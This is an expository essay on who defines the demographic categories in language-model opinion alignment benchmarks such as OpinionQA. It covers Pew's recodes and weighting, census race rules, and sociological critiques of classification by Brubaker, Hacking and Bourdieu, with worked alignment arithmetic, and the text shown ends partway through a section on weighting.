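# Who defines the demographic categories used in opinion alignment benchmarks

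## How an opinion benchmark compares a model with a group of people

An opinion alignment benchmark compares a language model's answers to survey questions with the answers of a human population. The results usually appear in a table with one row for each group of people, such as "Hispanic", "Female", "$100,000 or more" or "Independent". The score in each row measures how closely the model's answers match that group's answers. Researchers use these tables to judge whose views a model reflects and whose it misses. Someone had to choose the groups and decide how to assign people to them, and those choices may affect the scores.

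The categories fit some people badly. *U.S. Census changes how it identifies people by race and ethnicity* (Schneider, 2024), an Associated Press report, quotes Anna Eskamani, a Florida state representative whose parents are from Iran. When she was growing up, her family ticked "white" on forms because they did not know which other box would fit. Federal officials announced a separate Middle Eastern and North African category only in March 2024. Pew Research Center, which collected the polling data discussed below, also grouped Middle Eastern people under "White". Its *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018, updated December 2019) includes "Arab, Middle Eastern" among the examples for that answer. If someone with Eskamani's background had joined Pew's panel in those years and followed the examples, her opinions on guns or immigration would have been counted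 in the benchmark's "White" row, and the benchmark has no separate row for Iranian Americans.

### From a poll to a benchmark group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA benchmark from existing polls. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions on matters such as guns, privacy, family life and trust in science from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel (ATP), a standing panel of about 10,000 US adults. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each poll. For every respondent, Pew supplies the answers, some demographic details and a weight, which adjusts how much that person counts so that the sample matches the country better.

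For a question $q$ and a set of people $G$, the benchmark's reference point is the answer distribution

$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h\, F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ is the option that person $h$ chose and $w_h$ is that person's weight, scaled so that the weights within $G$ add up to 1. In plain words, $D_G(q)$ is the weighted share of $G$ that picked each option. The same sum over all respondents gives $D_O(q)$, the distribution for the US public as a whole.

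The sets $G$ come from Pew's demographic variables. An attribute is a trait researchers use to sort people, such as race or income. Researchers divide each attribute into categories, which are answers or codes such as "Hispanic". Sociologists tend to reserve the word "group" for people with mutual ties or a shared sense of belonging, so "benchmark group" is a safer name for people who only share a code in a data file. OpinionQA has 12 attributes. The right-hand column below lists the 22 categories that Santurkar and colleagues also used in a second test, on steering, described later.

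| Attribute | Categories | Used in the steering test |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Northeast, Midwest, South, West | Northeast, South |
| Sex | Male, Female | Male, Female |
| Age | 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65+ | none |
| Education | Less than high school; High school diploma or equivalent; Some college but no degree; Associate's degree; Bachelor's degree; Postgraduate degree | Less than high school; Bachelor's degree |
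| Race | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Other | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic |
| US citizen | Yes, No | none |
| Marital status | Married, Living with a partner, Divorced, Separated, Widowed, Never been married | none |
| Religion | Protestant, Roman Catholic, Mormon, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, Atheist, Agnostic, Other, Nothing in particular | Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Atheist |
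| Religious attendance | More than weekly, Weekly, One or two times a month, A few times a year, Seldom, Never | none |
| Party | Republican, Democrat, Independent, Something else | Republican, Democrat |
| Family income | Under $30,000; $30,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $75,000; $75,000 to $100,000; $100,000 or more | Under $30,000; $100,000 or more |
| Political ideology | Very conservative, Conservative, Moderate, Liberal, Very liberal | Conservative, Moderate, Liberal |

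Santurkar and colleagues refer to 60 demographic groups, but the middle column has 61 entries because it includes "Living with a partner". They list this category but leave it out of the results without explanation, so unmarried couples have no score as a group, although they answered Pew's questions.

Some of the categories are answers that respondents picked themselves. Others come out of a recode, a rule that turns raw survey answers into the fewer categories of a published variable. Education is a clear case. In the codebook, Pew Research Center offers panelists fourteen levels of schooling, from "No schooling completed" to a doctorate, and a recode folds the fourteen into the six that OpinionQA uses. A person who never went to school and a person who finished twelfth grade without a diploma both land in "Less than high school". The codebook also contains a coarser recode with three categories,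 so even with Pew's data in hand a benchmark designer has a choice to make. Region involves no question about region at all, since Pew derives it from the panelist's ZIP code. (OpinionQA's own table puts a question next to it anyway, and its wording for sex departs from Pew's as well.)

### Turning a model's output into an answer

A survey respondent picks one option, but a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, so a single question gives a whole distribution over the options. Santurkar and colleagues show the model the question with lettered options and the word "Answer:", then record the log probability of each letter. They leave out the "Refused" option, convert the rest back to probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is $D_m(q)$, the model's distribution for question $q$.

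In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which they prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat and ask how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's log probabilities are −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount", −13.4 for "Not too much" and −14.8 for "Not at all", or about 55%, 45% and almost zero for the other two. The procedure ignores anything else the model might have written. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answer letters typically held at least 30% of the total probability on average, which they considered reasonable, though it is a fairly low threshold. They also note that "LM opinions" is shorthand, and that they do not think of language models as having opinions of their own.

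What remains is to compare the two distributions. Most survey options have an order, and a good measure should respect it. If every human answers "A great deal", a model that puts everything on "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that puts everything on "Not at all", but a measure that only checks overlap option by option treats both as equally wrong. OpinionQA therefore uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal{WD}$. Number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and imagine each distribution as piles of earth on those numbers. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it has to travel. (A final hedging option such as "Neither" goes to the middle of the scale.) Alignment over a set of questions $Q$ is then

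$$\mathcal{A}(D_m, D_G; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

with $N$ the number of options, not counting refusal. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

On a question with four ordered options one step apart, the model's distribution might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the benchmark group's (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The distance between them is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. The model's running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the group's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. Alignment is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67.

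The two distributions are mirror images, with the model leaning towards "Not at all" as much as the people lean towards "A great deal", yet the score is high enough to look like two-thirds agreement. A score near 0 would require everyone to be at one end of the scale and the model at the other. The scores of text-davinci-003 with the 60 benchmark groups ranged from 0.66 to 0.72.

### Representativeness and steerability

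Santurkar and colleagues use the formula to measure representativeness, which is the alignment between a benchmark group's answers and the model's default answers. The default answers are those the model gives when the prompt contains only the question. They compute representativeness for each benchmark group and for the whole US public. A model has only one default distribution of answers, so it cannot score 1 with every group when groups disagree, as Democrats and Republicans do about guns.

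The nine models in the paper came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and were current in 2022–23, so the scores are now of historical interest. Base models, which had only learned to predict internet text, matched poorer respondents best. The OpenAI model ada scored 0.833 with people with incomes below $30,000 and 0.807 with those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The order was reversed for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. It scored 0.692 with the poorer group and 0.708 with the richer one. Each of the 60 benchmark groups resembled the US public more than any model did.

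These gaps between groups are small, and some disappear or reverse when the answer options are reordered. Santurkar and colleagues reran the test with the options in random order and concluded that the group trends stayed largely consistent. That seems fair for ideology and income, but less so for race and citizenship. With text-davinci-002 and Pew's order of options, "White" had the best score of the five racial categories (0.762), and citizens scored higher than non-citizens (0.762 against 0.751). With shuffled options, "White" dropped to fourth place at 0.705, and non-citizens scored higher than citizens (0.723 against 0.709). A claim that this model represented white Americans better than Hispanic Americans would have depended on the order of the options.

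Steerability is the alignment after the prompt has told the model whom to imitate. There are three versions of the prompt. One shows the model a previous survey question on, say, party, already answered "Democrat". Another has a short self-description ("In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat"), and the last is an instruction to answer as if one were a Democrat. For each question the best of the three counts:

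$$\mathcal{S}_m^G(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{c_G}\, \mathcal{A}(D_m(q; c_G), D_G(q))$$

where $c_G$ is the added text. Picking the best of three question by question flatters the model somewhat, since a lucky prompt counts and an unlucky one does not. The category now has two jobs, too. It sorts the human respondents, and it supplies the words that are supposed to bring their opinions to mind.

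The test covered 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. Most models moved somewhat closer to the 22 benchmark groups, but the differences between groups remained. The paper's summary lists people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people as poorly represented by every model. None of these groups is among the 22, so the experiment did not test whether steering would have improved their representation.

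Later research suggests that a steered model often produces a caricature. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared responses to persona prompts with data from the World Values Survey, a cross-national study of beliefs, and found that the prompts often collapsed a population's varied answers into one stereotyped response. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar with an Anthropic model in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 73.9% probability to "Morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of Russians had chosen.

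### What the formula takes as given

To compute $D_G(q)$, someone must first define who is in $G$. The formula then gives a score for any group of respondents, even one whose members have little in common, such as left-handed people or people born on a Tuesday.

A single score for a group can hide differences within it. Suppose the group in the worked example consists of two equal halves. One half answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0) and the other (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which average to the group's (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The model's alignment is 0.47 with the first half and 0.87 with the second, but the table would show only 0.67 for the whole group. Readers would see the 0.47 only if whoever drew up the categories had chosen to separate the two halves.

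If half of a benchmark group answers "A great deal", the other half answers "Not at all", and the model splits its probability evenly between those two options, the model scores a perfect 1 with the whole group but only 0.5 with each half. In general, a merged group never scores below the weighted average of its parts, because merging lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In small groups, by contrast, chance error in the answers tends to increase the distance and so lower the score. The OpenAI base model davinci scored 0.752 with Orthodox Christians, its lowest result for any of the twelve religious categories, and Orthodox Christians are presumably few in any of these polls. Santurkar and colleagues report the number of respondents per poll but not per benchmark group, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from differences in opinion and how much from sample size.

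How well a model appears to represent a group may depend more on how evenly the group's answers are spread than on what those answers are. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models were biased towards particular letters or positions, such as whichever option was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers became more evenly spread, and the models seemed to best represent the populations whose own answers were most evenly spread. The researchers found the same pattern in opinion surveys from earlier work. The answers of instruction-tuned models above 70 billion parameters did move somewhat towards the real census answers, so the finding may weaken with scale.

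In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked a newer model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, to write out its answers as percentages, then scored them with OpinionQA's alignment formula. Mongolia ranked second in alignment among 66 countries and regions. The model had seen virtually no Mongolian text, but Mongolia's answers were spread nearly evenly across the options. If an even spread also raises the scores of demographic categories, a broad category has an advantage over a narrow one, because grouping people who disagree tends to even out the category's answers.

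Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe, "not a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", and note that matching some groups more closely would be undesirable if it meant matching racist views. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in open conversation, and that respondents may adjust their answers to sound acceptable. Their caveats do not cover how the 60 groups are divided. Those divisions have stayed in use longer than the models tested in the paper. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, uses the same grouping variables, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests models as recent as GPT-6.1 Terra on one of OpinionQA's polls.

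Santurkar and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset that Durmus and colleagues built from cross-national surveys, groups people by country instead and uses a different measure of similarity. The problem of how to sort people remains, because a country's average hides much disagreement within it. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge this and say they needed some simplifying assumption of this kind to compute a score.

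## What the sociology of classification says about categories and groups

Readers who see a score for a country, or for a row labelled "Hispanic", may assume that the people it covers share more than the label. Sociologists and philosophers have argued about that assumption for decades. Most of them were writing about censuses, clinics or opinion polls, and some of their arguments apply to benchmark tables better than others.

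### When a category is also a group

In *Ethnicity without groups* (2003), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker defines a group narrowly, as people who interact, recognise one another, feel some solidarity and can act together. A category only classifies people, and is "at best a potential basis for group-formation". He calls confusing the two "groupism", which means talking of Whites or Hispanics as if each were a uniform bloc with clear borders and purposes of its own. He writes mainly about ethnicity but notes that people do the same with age, class, gender and religion, which cover a good part of OpinionQA's attributes.

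By this standard, "$100,000 or more" is only a category. Families in that income bracket don't meet or have leaders as a group, and a pay rise can move a household into it without changing whom anyone talks to. "Mormon" is much closer to a group, since Mormons have congregations, a church hierarchy and a strong sense of who belongs. OpinionQA presents both in the same kind of row and scores them the same way.

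The racial categories fall somewhere in between. Brubaker discusses what the historian David Hollinger called the "ethnoracial pentagon" of African Americans, Asian Americans, Whites, Native Americans and Latinos. With the partial exception of African Americans, he considers these to be categories rather than groups, promoted by political entrepreneurs and maintained by the routine counting of government offices. OpinionQA has a row for each except Native Americans, who presumably end up under "Other". Sweden, by contrast, legislated against ethnic discrimination in employment without recognising any racial group, as Banton notes in *What We Now Know about Race and Ethnicity*. A benchmark built on Swedish law would therefore have no race rows.

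Solidarity within a group also changes over time. Brubaker's example is Kosovo in the late 1990s, where the small Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serb policemen to provoke reprisals. The reprisals fell mostly on civilians, and they increased solidarity among Kosovo Albanians and among Kosovo Serbs. On his account, the tight-knit groups were more a result of the violence than its cause. He also describes Cluj, a Romanian city with a large Hungarian minority, where politicians kept up a bitter national conflict while residents' sense of belonging to either side generally stayed low. A label's prominence in politics is therefore a poor guide to how much the people it describes feel they have in common, and a benchmark that pools polls from 2017 to 2021 would miss any change in that feeling.

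Brubaker considers the objection that all concepts simplify and that "ethnic group" is good enough as a first approximation. He answers that, in a conflict, anyone who takes the group for granted will tend to believe the leaders who claim to speak for it. The objection is stronger for a table of survey answers, because people can share an opinion without ever having met, and an income bracket may predict views on taxation quite well. But the distinction between categories and groups still rules out going from "62% of respondents in this bracket chose this option" to "this is what the bracket thinks", as if its members had talked it over.

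The choice of label matters too. In a footnote, Brubaker quotes the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff, who observed that a speaker always has more than one correct way to categorise a person, and that each category has its own associated common-sense beliefs. A 70-year-old Hispanic widow in Texas who goes to Catholic Mass every week counts towards at least seven of OpinionQA's rows. Only three of them ("Hispanic", "Female" and "South") are in the steering test, whose prompts name one category at a time. Each of these correct labels would bring different associations to a model's answers.

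### Decisions that drop out of sight

According to Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), classifications are ordinarily invisible to the people who live with them. Each category, they argue, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They don't consider this bad in itself, since all classification does it, but they call it an ethical choice and a dangerous one. Jobs and regional fortunes can depend on it.

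Anyone can look up Pew's rule for "less than high school" in the codebook, but the results table shows only the label and a score. The boundary also favours a particular point of view, roughly that of an employer or a college admissions office, for whom the diploma is what counts. Someone interested in how literacy shapes political opinion would have drawn the line much lower and might have found two quite different sets of answers.

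Any list of categories also needs a residual category for people who don't fit the others, unless its makers are willing to turn those people away. OpinionQA has "Other" under both race and religion, and "Something else" under party. ("Nothing in particular", under religion, looks similar, but it describes the respondent's own position.) The makers of a form usually add a residual category out of courtesy or for completeness, but it becomes a problem when someone computes an opinion for it.

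In the religion attribute, "Hindu" is closer to a group than "Other" is. Some American Hindus are recent immigrants and others were born in the United States, and they differ in language, caste and devotion. Still, they have temples, festivals and associations, many of them recognise one another as Hindus, and they can disagree about what Hindus ought to think. "Other" might contain Sikhs, Wiccans and Baha'is, who share only the lack of their own option on the list, and ticking the same box gives a Wiccan no reason to care what a Sikh thinks.

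Who counts as "Other" depends on the rest of the list. Suppose Pew dropped the answer "Hindu" and Hindus moved to "Other". With $W$ for the total weight of each set of respondents, the new distribution would be

$$D_{\text{new Other}}(q) = \frac{W_{\text{Other}}\,D_{\text{Other}}(q) + W_{\text{Hindu}}\,D_{\text{Hindu}}(q)}{W_{\text{Other}} + W_{\text{Hindu}}}$$

Suppose 100 equally weighted people answer a yes-or-no question, and 30 of the 60 classed as "Other" and 32 of the 40 classed as "Hindu" say yes. Merging Hindus into "Other" raises that category's support from 50% to 62%, though nobody has changed their mind. If Pew instead gave Sikhs their own category, "Other" would also change, but "Hindu" would stay the same.

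The opinion of "Other" is therefore a well-defined average over the people the list left out, but it isn't a view that anyone holds as an "Other". The average is still useful because a very low score would suggest that a model serves people outside the main categories badly, and deleting the row would hide them. The steering test includes "Hindu" but none of the residual categories, perhaps because no one could write a sensible instruction to answer as an "Other" would. A larger sample would not change what "Other" means, although it would reduce the chance error in a small row such as "Hindu".

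### How "Hispanic" acquired members

Categories can change the people in them. In *Kinds of People* (2007), the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect. Experts classify some people and study them, the people respond to the classification, and the experts then have to revise what they thought they knew. Hacking calls such people moving targets. Sometimes the process also produces a kind of person who did not exist before, which he calls "making up people".

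Hacking's fullest example, in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. Their first patients had two or three personalities each, and within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect more personalities and drew them out, and talk shows spread the idea. In 1991 Hacking visited a bar for people who lived this way. He argues that in 1955 multiple personality "was not a way to be a person", meaning that nobody experienced themselves or dealt with family and employers in those terms, and that by 1985 it had become one. He does not claim that the doctors invented the patients' unhappiness.

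"Hispanic" has a similar history outside medicine. Reports from the 1960 census put Latin American immigrants under "white" with Americans of European descent, which proved controversial. Puerto Ricans, Mexicans and Cubans had come to the United States by different routes and largely settled in different places. Cristina Mora's *Making Hispanics* (2014) describes how activists, officials and media executives turned them into one population with one name in the 1970s and 1980s.

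Each party had its own use for the name. Activists wanted poverty and unemployment rates to show the government, and there were no separate rates for a population counted as "white". Census Bureau officials wanted a fuller count and needed help getting people to fill in the form. They asked a sample of households about Spanish origin in 1970 and every household in 1980. Spanish-language broadcasters promoted the census to their viewers and could then use the results to sell advertisers a single national audience, which was worth more than several regional ones.

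None of this required people to feel Hispanic beforehand, but it gave them many occasions to start. A child who grew up in the 1980s saw the word on school forms and heard it on the news. A campaign organiser could appeal to Hispanic voters, and some people responded. Hacking lists five elements in any story of this type. Here they are the classification "Hispanic", the people it covers, institutions such as the Census Bureau and the television networks, knowledge in the form of counts and market sizes, and the experts who produce that knowledge, such as demographers and pollsters. By Hacking's test, being Hispanic in the national sense was barely a way to be a person in 1955 but had become one a generation later.

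Mora argues against the view that a shared language and culture made the Hispanic category more or less inevitable, but the two accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Brubaker points out that people who try to create a group succeed partly because of the cultural material available to them, and the Spanish language was a major source of such material. But the language did not settle where the group's boundary should run, or whether a Cuban banker in Miami and a Mexican farmworker in California belonged in the same group.

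Identifying with a category also does not by itself make people a group. Brubaker credits Max Weber with the point that belief in a common descent makes joint action easier but does not on its own create a community. Many of the respondents in OpinionQA's "Hispanic" row may well call themselves Hispanic if asked, but that doesn't show whether the identity is related to their answers about privacy or trust in science.

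Two cautions apply to this use of Hacking. First, he says that ethnicity fits his framework but sets it aside, partly because people have always sorted one another into "us" and "them", while he is interested in classifications that come from the sciences. "Hispanic" is a borderline case because it came from a census, lobbying and a media business, with help from demographers. Second, Tsou (2025) argues that classifications with a biological basis support stable predictions despite looping. That is a reasonable limit on Hacking's thesis in psychiatry, but it helps opinion benchmarks very little, because religion, party, income and the rest are social attributes, and even for age and sex the benchmarks measure opinions, not biology.

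### What goes into a percentage

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to how polls combine people's answers. He argued that public opinion does not exist in the form that pollsters and their clients suppose. In his view, pollsters always assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He called the resulting percentage an "artefact", and a politically useful one, because politicians who once claimed that God was on their side can now claim that public opinion is.

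Bourdieu begins with the people who do not answer. Suppose a poll asks whether respondents favour the government, and 20% say yes, 50% say no and 30% give no reply. A newspaper can print those three figures, or drop the 30% and recalculate, which gives 29% in favour and 71% against. He regards dropping them as a theoretical decision, though it looks like arithmetic, because the people who give no reply are not a random group. In the surveys he studied, women gave no reply more often than men, and the gap widened as questions became more political. Less educated people gave no reply more often as questions demanded more knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether to punish children, the rate of non-reply hardly differed between social classes.

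If the same pattern holds in the United States, leaving out refusals affects some benchmark rows more than others, and "Less than high school" would be among the worst affected. Its distribution would describe only the members who felt entitled to answer. The pattern may not hold, since Bourdieu's evidence is French and half a century old, and people who join a standing panel have already shown that they don't mind being asked. In that case, Bourdieu's other worry applies, that people answer a question they have never thought about, or a different question from the one on the page, and their answers look like ordinary opinions in the data.

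OpinionQA applies the same recalculation to models when it rescales the probabilities of the answer letters. As a result, a model that would mostly have written something other than an answer letter still appears in the table with a complete set of views.

Bourdieu's objection that polls count all opinions equally applies less to opinion alignment benchmarks. He argues that in real life people form opinions under pressure from others and by choosing between organised camps. He describes an experiment in which ten people judged two pieces of metal to be the same length. The researchers then privately asked nine of them to say otherwise, and the tenth began to doubt what he had seen. Similarly, an education minister responds to phone calls from deans, not to survey averages. These pressures matter for forecasting a crisis, though Bourdieu grants that polls forecast elections well in calm times.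 But a benchmark measures whose answers a model resembles. For that purpose, it seems right to count a dean and a cleaner equally, as long as nobody treats the total as a measure of political force.

His point about the choice of questions is the most useful of the three. Bourdieu and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions on education. They found fewer than twenty from 1960 to 1963 and more than two hundred after the student revolt of May 1968. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and seldom asked whether the curriculum should change. Their questions reflected the concerns of people who could pay for polls.

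The choice of questions can reverse what a poll seems to find about a category. When political sociologists of the time described the working class as authoritarian, Bourdieu replied that this was "neither true nor false". Support for change rose with social position on questions about sexual freedom or non-repressive schooling, but fell on questions about whether teachers should strike or show solidarity with other public employees. The working class would therefore look conservative in a poll that asked mostly about morals and radical in one that asked mostly about strikes.

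An alignment score is an average over questions, so it has the same weakness. A model might score 0.9 with the "Under $30,000" group on moral questions and 0.6 on questions about work and pay. If four-fifths of the questions are about morals, the overall score is 0.84. With an even mix it is 0.75, though the people and the model are the same. OpinionQA took both its questions and its categories from Pew, and both affect each group's score.

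Vyalykh's *And Yet It Does Exist!* (2021) disputes Bourdieu's basic charge that polled opinion is tendentious, artificial and partisan. Even a reader who agrees with Vyalykh about national polls might hesitate over a benchmark. The French at least argue with one another about issues such as the railways, but people in the income bracket "$100,000 or more" may have had no opinion as a group about facial recognition before a researcher added up their answers.

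### The charge of essentialism

Essentialism is the belief that members of a category share an underlying nature that explains how they think or act. Someone who remarks that women worry more about guns than men do may only be reporting a survey. The remark becomes essentialist if the speaker takes it that being a woman is what produces the worry, whatever a particular woman's circumstances. A critic could bring the charge against opinion benchmarks in three steps:

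1. A benchmark selects people by category.
2. It reports one distribution of opinion for each category.
3. Readers and developers then treat that distribution as the group's view.

The critic concludes that benchmarks teach people, and perhaps models, to think of "Hispanic" or "Female" as natures with opinions attached.

Benchmarks select people by category, but doing so doesn't require believing that the people in a category share an inner nature. A researcher can compare the South with the Midwest without supposing that Southerners have an essence. Residual rows are the clearest case, since no one believes that the people counted as "Other" share an inner nature.

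Reporting one distribution per category is less crude than the charge of essentialism suggests, because a distribution shows disagreement within the category. In the earlier worked example, the benchmark group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model with a stereotype of this group might put everything on the most popular answer. Its running totals would then differ from the group's by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving a distance of 1.0 and an alignment of 0.67. The model whose answers were the mirror image of the group's gets the same score. A measure built on essentialist lines would be unlikely to penalize a stereotype that heavily.

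The single score in the results table hides some disagreement, and so do the full distributions, because they treat each question separately. Two populations could both split 50–50 on gun control and 50–50 on immigration. In one, the people who favour gun control also favour immigration, while in the other they oppose it. The coalitions are completely different, yet every distribution in the two datasets is identical. A benchmark of this type therefore can't show which factions a category contains, and it is easier to imagine a shared outlook when readers can't see the factions.

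The argument depends mostly on the step about readers and developers, which is a claim about habits that only a study of readers could settle. Brubaker cites work by anthropologists and psychologists that gives it some indirect support. They found that everyday ethnic and racial categories tend to be essentialising, so many readers will already have the habit. Steering prompts come closer to building it in. A developer who tells a model only that it is Hindu, and then uses its answers in place of a survey of Hindus, is relying on the label alone to produce Hindus' opinions. The steering test itself doesn't assume that this works, since it only measures how well a model given the label matches the group's answers.

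Readers who infer from a gap between two categories that membership affects opinion can be wrong, because the gap may come from a difference in age. Suppose that 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people support some policy, and that this is true in both category A and category B. If 70% of A is under 50, support in A is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40, or 54%. If only 40% of B is under 50, support in B is 48%. The table shows a six-point gap between A and B that is entirely due to age. Brubaker warns of a "coding bias" in accounts of conflict, where observers attribute conflict to ethnicity because ethnic labels are readily available. A table that breaks opinion down by race, but not by age within race, encourages the same mistake.

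But a constructed category can still explain something, which critics of essentialism can overlook. Brubaker argues that race can be real and coercive even if there are no races, because systems of classification have consequences when powerful organisations use them. If police officers and landlords treat people differently according to whether they see them as Black, those people will share experiences that influence their views on policing and housing. The "Black" row can therefore reflect a real effect of race even if the people in it share no inner nature. This also complicates the arithmetic above. Discrimination can lower a person's income, so an analyst who compares only people with equal incomes may remove part of the effect of being classified as Black.

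Defenders of the categories can also use looping to argue that a label can become more accurate with use. Hacking imagines officials of the Persian Empire sorting conquered peoples for tax collection, including some peoples that had not existed as such before. Over time, the officials classify more and more individuals, who come to describe themselves in the same terms. If the label "Hispanic" has had a similar effect, Hispanic respondents may now resemble one another in outlook more than their grandparents resembled one another, and the category will predict their answers better than it would have in 1970.

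Jessica Laimann's *Capricious Kinds* explains why greater accuracy of this kind does not settle the matter. Laimann argues that feedback that stabilises a category raises problems of its own for anyone who studies the category, although philosophers who debate looping have mostly worried about feedback that makes a category unstable. In the case of "Hispanic", the regularity that makes the row a good predictor would owe something to the census forms, broadcasters and campaigns that used the label. A benchmark can use the regularity regardless of its origin, but an essentialist would have to claim that the regularity would persist if all of those institutions stopped using the word.

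## Who decides, from the federal standard to the benchmark table

Several organisations help define a benchmark row such as "Hispanic", and most of them had finished their part before anyone thought of testing a language model. The table lists them in the order they act.

| Who | What they decide | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | The minimum categories for race and ethnicity in federal data | What private pollsters ask |
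| Census Bureau | The wording of census questions and the rules for sorting unusual answers | OMB's minimum categories |
| Pew Research Center | Its own questions, its recodes and the variables it releases | The official population figures it uses for weighting |
| Benchmark authors | Which attributes to use and which categories to merge | Details that Pew never collected or didn't release |
| Later users | Whether to keep the benchmark's groups | The groups, if they want scores comparable with earlier ones |

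Respondents supply the answers but don't define the categories. *Who Are You?* (Keeter, Brown and Popky, 2024) sums up Pew's rule as "You are who you say you are – usually". People choose their own answer from a list that someone else wrote, and someone else decides which answers to combine.

### What the government decides

OMB's standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, covers race and ethnicity, which is one of OpinionQA's twelve attributes. The standard binds federal agencies, and the Census Bureau writes its questions to comply with it.

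The Bureau still has a lot of discretion. Keeter and colleagues describe an extensive set of rules for placing people in the federal categories. Under the rules when they wrote, if someone ticked only "some other race" and wrote in "Haitian" and "Moroccan", the Bureau would reclassify them as Black and White, because it counted Haitian origins as Black and North African origins as White. If someone leaves the race question blank, the Bureau usually assumes they are the same race as another household member.

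Decisions at this level can change the apparent make-up of the country. OMB's standard stayed the same between 2010 and 2020, but the census count of multiracial people rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) to 33.8 million (10.2%). Keeter and colleagues think the true share grew somewhat but attribute most of the jump to changes in the question format and in how the Bureau cleaned the data.

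### Why Pew follows the census on race

Pew is a private organisation and could ask about race however it liked, but it follows the census in asking about Hispanic origin first and race second. Keeter and colleagues give three reasons. First, the Census Bureau's questions match the definitions in federal law and OMB's reporting rules, and governments often use the results for policies that take race into account. Second, the Bureau tests its questions extensively before putting them to more than 300 million people. Third, Pew weights its samples to match census figures, which requires questions comparable with the Bureau's.

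The testing is an advantage, though it doesn't guarantee that people recognise themselves in the categories. In a 2020 Pew survey, Hispanic adults were more likely than White or Black adults to say the census questions did not reflect their race and origin very well. Still, the categories can accommodate most answers. When Pew asked people that year to describe their race and ethnicity in their own words, about 79% gave an answer that researchers could map onto the traditional census categories, 18% gave no answer, and most of the rest objected to the question or wrote something irrelevant, such as "Taxpayer".

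The need for weighting constrains Pew more than the other two reasons do, because it affects the arithmetic of every poll.

### How weighting holds categories in place

Tian, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology*, describe how Pew weighted a poll in June 2025. Nearly half of the 6,871 respondents were Black Americans whom Pew had added from another panel to measure their opinions more precisely. Without weights, the national results would have heavily overrepresented their views.

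Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then calibrates the weights so the sample matches known population shares, and trims them at the 1st and 99th percentiles so a few people don't count for too much.

A common way to calibrate is raking. The pollster takes one attribute, such as age, and multiplies every respondent's weight by

$$\frac{\text{target share of the respondent's category}}{\text{current weighted share of that category}}$$

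and then does the same for the next attribute. Fixing the second attribute usually disturbs the first, so the pollster goes round again until all of them match.

In a country where half of adults are under 50 and 40% have a degree, a sample of 100 people might include too many older people and too many graduates.

| Respondents | Number in sample | After matching age | After matching education | Final total | Final weight per person |
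|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 20 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| Under 50, no degree | 20 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 1.71 |
| 50 or over, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 0.60 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 1.29 |

Matching education raises the under-50s to about 53% of the total, which is too many, so the pollster adjusts for age again. The corrections shrink with each round until the totals settle.

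If 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy, regardless of age, support is 58% in the raw sample and 52% after weighting. Weighting also changes the benchmark rows. Among people under 50, support falls from 55% to about 50%, because the raw sample had too many young graduates.

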